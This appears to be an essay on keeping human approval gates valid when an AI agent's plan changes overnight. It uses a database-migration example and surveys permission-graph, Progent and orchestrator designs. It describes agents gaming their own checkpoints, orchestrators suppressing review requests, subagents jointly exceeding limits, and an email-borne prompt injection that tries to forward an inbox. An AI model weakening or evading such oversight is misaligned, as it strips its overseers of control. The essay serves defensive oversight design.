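| Compare record counts after the copy | The copy never finishes, because new changes keep arriving | Compare the two databases, including changes since the snapshot, before any service moves |
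| Approve the switch to the new database | The services will move one at a time | Approve the move of the first service that customers use |
| Approve the deletion of the old database | The old database will be missing new data long before the deletion | Approve the first move that makes going back lose data, and keep the deletion gate as well |

The agent can take the snapshot and let replication run without her. At 2 a.m. on Saturday, it is ready to move the search page, so it stops and waits for her to wake at 7. The five-hour delay doesn't affect customers because the website still runs on the old database.

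She reads in the request that the copying tool failed and that replication sends changes only from the old database to the new one. The two databases currently match. The search page could move back to the old database at any time, but once customer accounts or orders move, going back would lose whatever customers had entered since.

With these facts, she approves the search page and tells the agent to set up replication in the other direction before it moves anything else. This changes the plan again, so the procedure runs a second time. The old database will now keep receiving new orders, and the system starts monitoring whether it does. If the reverse replication stops, her approval for the remaining moves lapses. When the deletion request arrives on Sunday, she can still refuse it without losing a day and a half of orders.

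The example turns out well partly because its main failure was already known when its gates were rewritten. In a real job, the system would have to work out from the new plan that moving the order service defeats the purpose of a gate on deletion. A model that understands databases could probably do that, but nobody seems to have measured how often models get such inferences right.

The new gates also have to apply to every agent involved. Zhou and Zhang warn that a subagent can keep working after its parent changes the plan, so their shared scaffold has to enforce the gates. Withdrawing permission doesn't cancel a request that another service has already received, so the system has to check whether that request took effect.

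### What existing systems can do

*Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to the third step. It describes a system that stores a user's approvals as a graph, in which each item has a version number and points to the facts and permissions it depends on. When something changes, the system updates that item and everything that depends on it, and leaves the rest alone.

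In one example, a user authorizes flights for two passengers at up to $100 each. If the second passenger's date changes and the fare rises to $120, the system asks the user to raise the limit for that passenger only. It also asks separately about new consequences. If a user pays for a $348 flight with a nonrefundable $500 certificate, for instance, approving the payment doesn't count as accepting the loss of the other $152.

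The system was tested with three models on 164 airline and retail tasks each. The number of runs with an unsafe change fell from 75 of 492 without the system to 8 with it. The agents completed at least as many tasks with the system as without it in five of the six combinations of model and domain, so refusing to act doesn't alone explain the drop.

A second test, ClosureBench, changed users' permissions or the surrounding facts before an agent acted, and limited how many missing facts or approvals the user would supply.

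| What the system does after a change | Safely completed with up to 4 answers | With up to 16 answers | Cases with an unsafe action, with up to 4 answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reuses old approvals without checking them | 25.0% | 25.0% | 702 |
| Cancels every approval | 37.5% | 79.2% | 0 |
| Cancels only affected approvals and asks for the smallest missing set | 91.7% | 100% | 0 |

Canceling everything is safe, but the user then has to re-answer questions that the change didn't affect. These users were simulated, and ClosureBench scripted their answers, so neither test shows whether a tired person would judge the remaining questions well. A developer also has to specify which facts each action depends on. That is feasible for booking flights, but an agent that adopts replication halfway through a job may take actions whose dependencies nobody has described.

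The best-tested example of the fourth step is Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a system that rewrites an agent's permissions as it works. A model turns the user's request into rules about which tools the agent may use and with what inputs, and anything the rules don't allow is blocked. As results come in, the model proposes new rules. A solver, a program that checks logical conditions exactly, then determines whether the new rules would allow any tool call that the old ones didn't. The new rules need approval if they would, and otherwise take effect automatically.

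In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. At first, the agent has permission only to search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent mail to the user's Slack account, so the agent needs approval for more tools. Once the user's Slack name is known, the system automatically restricts posting to that account. If another email contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the agent would need expanded permissions to send mail, which an approver can refuse.

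Progent reduced the success rate of attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo, a test of attacks hidden in what agents read, and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on a second benchmark, ASB. The main tests accepted every proposed expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user, so these reductions don't depend on good human review. The initial rules alone reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5 percent, so most of the protection came before any update. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6 percent of updates were expansions.

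Protecting an agent against malicious text doesn't necessarily protect it against divergence. When Wang and colleagues ran Progent on their airline and retail tasks, 45 of the 492 runs still had an unsafe change, and agents completed fewer retail tasks than they did without it. Progent was a rival to their own system, but the difference is plausible because Progent checks whether a tool call is within the current rules, while their graph also checks whether the approval behind the call is still valid.

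*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that is mainly relevant to the last step. The user edits and accepts a written plan, watches the agent work through it, and can pause it to change the steps ahead. The agent can also interrupt the user, but it is instructed to do so only when it needs clarification or help, and only after other agents in the system have failed. Under that rule, the agent in the database job might never have asked about replication, because replication worked. Mozannar and colleagues chose the wording of the instructions through informal testing, and they note that there is no ground truth for when an interruption is right.

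Existing systems therefore cover the five steps unevenly:

| Step | Tested | Still a proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Record | Approvals linked to the facts they depend on (Wang and colleagues) | Recording the reviewer's purpose and using it later |
| Watch | Monitors on the facts behind a plan (Veloso and colleagues) | Watching for all four kinds of change on a long agent task |
| Mark | Suspending only the affected approvals (Wang and colleagues) | Doing so for assumptions written in ordinary language |
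| Write | New permission rules during a task (Shi and colleagues) | Deriving new review points from the purpose of old ones |
| Show | Requests for only what is missing, with simulated users (Wang and colleagues) | Explaining a changed plan to a real reviewer hours into a task |

### Who should write the new gate?

The working agent is the first to know that the plan has changed, and it usually understands the new plan best. But it has a task to finish, and gates slow it down. A separate model isn't trying to finish the task, but it has to reconstruct the plan from what it can see, and it may misread what the user agreed to, as automated reviewers do. A policy engine, a program that applies fixed rules, gives the same answer every time, and the agent can't persuade it to make an exception. But it can't work out that one-way replication threatens the company's ability to roll back. The engineer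 has the authority to decide but is asleep while the agent works.

*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a design in which a specification written beforehand lists the actions that always need review, and the system enforces those checkpoints. An agent can also request a review when it is uncertain, and a coordinating program, the orchestrator, can start one if it detects unusual behavior or rising costs across the whole job.

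The orchestrator may propose new agents, tools or permissions during a task, but it can't put them into effect by itself. A separate, rule-based monitor checks each proposal against the specification. The specification also limits how many subagents an agent may create and what they may do. Widening these limits requires authorization from outside the orchestrator.

This division is sensible, but it lets the orchestrator decide whether an agent's request for review reaches a person. If the orchestrator is itself a language model working to complete the task, it could dismiss a request that the person needed to see. Sending these requests straight to the person would avoid this but cause more interruptions.

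Luo and Leon-Garcia ran their prototype 50 times on each of three sample applications. In half the runs, they showed every agent all the tools, including ones it wasn't allowed to use. Agents in those runs proposed 187 actions outside their permissions, and the prototype blocked all of them. In a set of 75 runs, 72 followed a distinct path, even though each application's specification stayed the same. This variety is another reason to prefer action-class gates to stage gates. The runs show that the pauses for human review work, but a script approved every request, so they didn't test how well people would use those pauses.

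For the database job, the most promising arrangement is probably to have the agent propose new checkpoints and a separate model look for missing ones. A rule-based check would then determine which changes can take effect while the engineer sleeps.

### Automatic changes that only tighten

An agent that chooses its own checkpoints controls its own oversight. It could put checkpoints where it expects easy approval, or describe a major change as a minor one. It could also weaken oversight without intending to deceive anyone, for example if it is focused on finishing the task and judges that a checkpoint is no longer necessary.

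The usual answer is to let automatic changes tighten oversight but never loosen it. Progent applies this rule to permissions, and Shi and colleagues call the result monotonic confinement. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that the current rules allow and A(P′) is the set that the proposed rules allow, the change is automatic only when:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

This means the old rules already allowed every call that the new rules allow. The same test works for gates if A is the set of actions the agent may take without asking. Adding a gate shrinks this set, so the new gate can take effect immediately, but removing a gate enlarges it, so a person has to agree. Replacing a gate involves both, so the new gate starts right away and the old one stays until a person removes it. In the database job, the new gate, placed before the first service is moved, would take effect on Friday night, while the obsolete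 record count would stay on the list until the engineer cleared it in the morning.

The source of the reason for loosening a checkpoint also matters. Zhou and Zhang distinguish between information that helps an agent choose among permitted options and authority to add new ones. An agent can use a company directory to look up an approved recipient's address, but an instruction in a document to copy in someone else doesn't authorize it to do so. Similarly, the copying tool's failure was a good reason to change the method but didn't authorize the agent to drop a gate.

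The tighten-only rule prevents an agent from removing gates but doesn't ensure that the agent will propose new ones. An agent that regards replication as "another way of copying" might not report a change of plan. Some triggers therefore have to be events that the scaffold can detect without relying on the agent's report, such as the first use of a replication command or a new set of credentials.

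The set of permitted actions can also stay the same while those actions become more harmful. Suppose the engineer had allowed the agent to redirect services as part of a switch she could reverse. After the agent chose one-way replication, the same command could leave the company unable to switch back. The formula compares only permissions, so its result would not change.

Tightening oversight can do damage too, because a new checkpoint can halt the agent between two steps that depend on each other. Like a stop request, a new checkpoint should usually take effect at the next safe stopping point.

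Finally, a person can approve the wrong expansion, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover this. Approval fatigue makes this limitation serious and is a strong reason to keep expansion requests rare.

### Too many requests, false alarms and slow drift

Regeneration could easily make approval fatigue worse. Suppose a job has 12 standing approvals and its plan changes five times in a night. A system that canceled every approval each time would generate 60 requests. If each change affected only two approvals, a system that canceled only those would generate 10. Anthropic's testers rarely refused a dangerous command after 50 or more other prompts, so the difference could determine whether the engineer still reads each request.

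Grouping requests also helps. Zhou and Zhang suggest reusing an approval while its conditions hold and combining related actions into one clearly limited request. In the morning, the engineer could decide about all four services together, since the main question is the same for each. Even a good system would leave open how many agents she can supervise. Tomašev and colleagues relate this to the "span of control" in human organizations, the number of workers one manager can handle, which varies with the kind of work. They consider it crucial to establish how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors.

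False alarms add to the load. If a system checks 20 assumptions every minute during an eight-hour overnight run, and each check has a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm, it will produce about 10 false alarms a night. Other alarms are accurate but irrelevant, because the condition will hold again by the time it matters. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* gives the example of a traffic jam on a road that the traveler won't reach for several hours, and points out that monitoring itself uses resources.

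Santos-Grueiro proposes checking an assumption only when the agent is about to act on it. This avoids most false alarms, but it can waste hours of work if the assumption stopped being true early in the night. For the database job, it would make sense to check continuously whether the old database is receiving orders, because every minute without them makes it harder to switch back to it. The engineer's approval to delete the old database needs checking only right before the deletion.

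Gradual drift is harder to catch because no single change may be large enough to trigger a request for approval. Suppose the system asks for a new approval whenever the agent changes more than 10 percent of its plan at once. If the agent makes five revisions of 8 percent each, spread randomly over the plan, about a third of it will have changed without a request. If the system instead compared each version with the plan the engineer approved, it would request approval at the second revision.

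The same applies to limits that several agents share. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user authorizes an agent to buy one item, and the agent delegates the purchase to two subagents, each allowed to buy one. Both stay within their own limits, but together they can buy two items. To prevent this, the system has to keep a shared count and reserve the item for one subagent before either buys it.

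Cumulative comparisons can't detect a change in something that nobody recorded. If the engineer had never mentioned going back to the old database, the system would have had no assumption to monitor. The fixed rule about where live services write new data would still have stopped the agent. So would a limit on how long it could work before the engineer compared the current plan with the one she had approved on Friday.
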